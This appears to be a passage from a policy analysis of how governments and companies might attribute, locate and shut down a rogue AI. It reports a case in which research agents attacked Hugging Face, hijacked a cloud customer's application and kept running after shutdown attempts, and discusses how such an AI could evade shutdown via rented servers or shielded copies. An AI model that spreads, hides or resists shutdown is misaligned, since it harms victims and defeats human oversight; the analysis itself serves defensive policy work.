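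The four groups had 11 to 14 members each, 50 in total. Seven were current or former senior officials, ten were current or former government staff, and 33 were analysts from RAND and elsewhere. All eleven people in the fourth group had government experience, compared with only one of the twelve in the third.

Smith and colleagues found that the participants' advice depended on whom they blamed for the attack. If China was responsible, they saw it as an act of war and wanted to deter or forestall Chinese action elsewhere, for example around Taiwan. If terrorists were responsible, they wanted a broad international coalition that included China. If a rogue AI was responsible, they wanted China's immediate help to secure networks and stop the agents from spreading. It would be very hard for the United States to prepare to fight China near Taiwan while asking it to open its networks to a joint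 search.

Participants also worried about further attacks while they waited for better evidence, and said this uncertainty would push them towards more aggressive action. They looked for measures that would make sense whoever was responsible, such as strengthening the defences of critical infrastructure, isolating data centres that might be compromised and preparing to disable dangerous robots. These measures would give investigators time, though isolating a data centre could cut off innocent customers.

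The exercises show how officials and analysts might use an attribution, but not whether investigators could make one, because the facilitators told the participants the answer. In the Hugging Face case, attribution took slightly longer than the fictional week in the exercises, even though both companies were cooperating and neither suspected a foreign government of planting false evidence.

An army that mistakes a civilian for an insurgent may kill an innocent person and lose the neighbours' help. Similarly, a government could lose China's help by mistaking a rogue AI for a Chinese attack, when China controls many of the machines the government needs to search.

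### Who may switch it off

Once investigators know where a rogue AI is running, someone still needs the authority to stop it. A developer has that authority over its own machines. OpenAI needed nobody's permission to stop the tests on 20 July and could have stopped them on 27 June.

Stopping every copy was harder, even though OpenAI was looking for its own models on its own systems. By 23 July its staff had reported that they had shut down all work involving that family of research models, but on 29 July they found another version still running, with little traffic.

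Hugging Face had much less control. It could cancel the agents' access, but the models were running at OpenAI, where some agents remained active for another week. The agents had also taken over an application belonging to a customer of Modal, a cloud provider. Modal controlled the machines, so Hugging Face had to contact Modal to get the agents locked out. This meant interfering with the account of a customer who was also a victim.

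If a rogue AI instead rented a server and paid its bills, the cloud provider could probably shut it down lawfully in most countries. The provider would usually rely on its contract with the customer, since few laws deal with rogue AI directly. These contracts often let a provider suspend customers who attack others, break the law or give false information about themselves.

These terms would easily cover an AI that attacked Hugging Face from a rented server, but they might not cover one that wrote software for clients and rented its server through a real person who gave honest details. The provider would then have to decide whether to cut off a paying customer on suspicion alone. A court would treat the person or company named on the account as the customer, because an AI has no legal standing. If the suspicion was wrong, that customer could sue, although cloud contracts usually limit what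 a provider has to pay.

The provider might prefer to let the police decide, but it can't always show them what it has found. In the United States, the Stored Communications Act generally prevents providers from giving the government the contents of a customer's files without a legal order. It makes an exception for emergencies that threaten death or serious injury. A provider could probably use this exception for an AI that was attacking a hospital, but probably not for one that was quietly earning money.

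The rules are different again for hijacked machines. An owner can switch off her own computer, but the victim of an attack generally can't legally break into the computer it came from. American law makes unauthorised access a crime and has no exception for victims who hack back. The police can sometimes act with a court's permission. In 2021 a federal court in Texas let the FBI remotely delete malicious code from hundreds of American computers without asking the owners first. A judge might allow the same for a rogue AI on hijacked machines, but an American warrant gives the FBI no authority over a server in another country.

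Investigators' work is simpler when the AI's operator is known. In August 2026, Alabama's attorney general sent OpenAI a subpoena about the Hugging Face attack, which required the company to answer questions. If a rogue AI had escaped its developer, investigators could still question the developer, but the developer might no longer be able to turn the AI off.

### When nobody can say where it is

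If investigators can't locate a rogue AI, they can't ask a provider or a court to shut it down. In the RAND paper *Evaluating Select Global Technical Options for Countering a Rogue AI*, Vermeer (2025) considers what governments might do if such a system had spread around the world and posed an imminent, catastrophic threat. He examines a global internet shutdown, an electromagnetic pulse from nuclear explosions high above the Earth, and specialised AI tools. In principle, a country could use these measures on its own and at short notice. Vermeer told Vox that people "throw out these wild options as viable possibilities".

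In 2011 Egypt's government cut most of the country off the internet for about five days by giving orders to a handful of providers. The global internet, however, has no single switch, because it consists of tens of thousands of separately run networks. Disconnecting them also wouldn't turn off the computers. A rogue AI running on its own server could keep working, and its copies could contact each other again when the connections returned.

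An internet shutdown would at least keep the copies apart while people searched for them, but the searchers would lose the internet too. Hugging Face and OpenAI found the source of their attack by exchanging information and comparing logs, many of which security companies now collect over the internet. Hospitals, banks and food suppliers would also lose connections they depend on.

An electromagnetic pulse might destroy the hardware. A nuclear explosion high above the atmosphere produces a pulse that can damage electronics and power lines over a huge area. In 1962 an American test about 400 kilometres above the Pacific put out streetlights in Hawaii, roughly 1,400 kilometres away. An explosion at that height has a direct line to about 3% of the Earth's surface. Reaching all of it would take at least 34 explosions, even with no overlap, and the pulse would be weaker towards the edges of each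 area. The pulses would damage power grids and water pumps as well as data centres. A copy on a shielded computer, or on a disk in a metal cabinet, might survive.

Disabling every accelerator in the world to stop a rogue AI would mostly harm other users. If the AI had a hundred cells with eight accelerators each, it would be using 800 of the world's more than 15 million H100 equivalents. The shutdown would affect nearly 19,000 accelerators the AI wasn't using for every one that it was.

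An AI tool that searched for the rogue system and removed it might do less damage, but it would have to recognise its target. Suppose the rogue AI was on one of the about 540,000 eight-chip servers that do not belong to the five largest owners. If the tool searched them all and wrongly attacked one in a thousand, it would disable about 540 servers that were not running the rogue AI. The tool would also break into other people's machines, so a government would need legal authority to use it as well as a good detector.

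An internet shutdown or an electromagnetic pulse would appeal to the authorities for the same reason as indiscriminate force in a civil war, because they wouldn't have to find out who is responsible. Unlike burning a village, though, a pulse might destroy the target directly, and the owners of ruined data centres would have little reason to join the AI.

But the authorities could lose information much as armies do, because they would depend on the owners of affected networks to tell them what a rogue AI was doing. If a report could lead to the shutdown of its whole region, a company that noticed something strange might restart its machines and say nothing. Governments could make reporting less risky by promising in advance to disconnect only the affected machines and to compensate the owner, which would serve the same purpose as the anonymous telephone line in northern Iraq.
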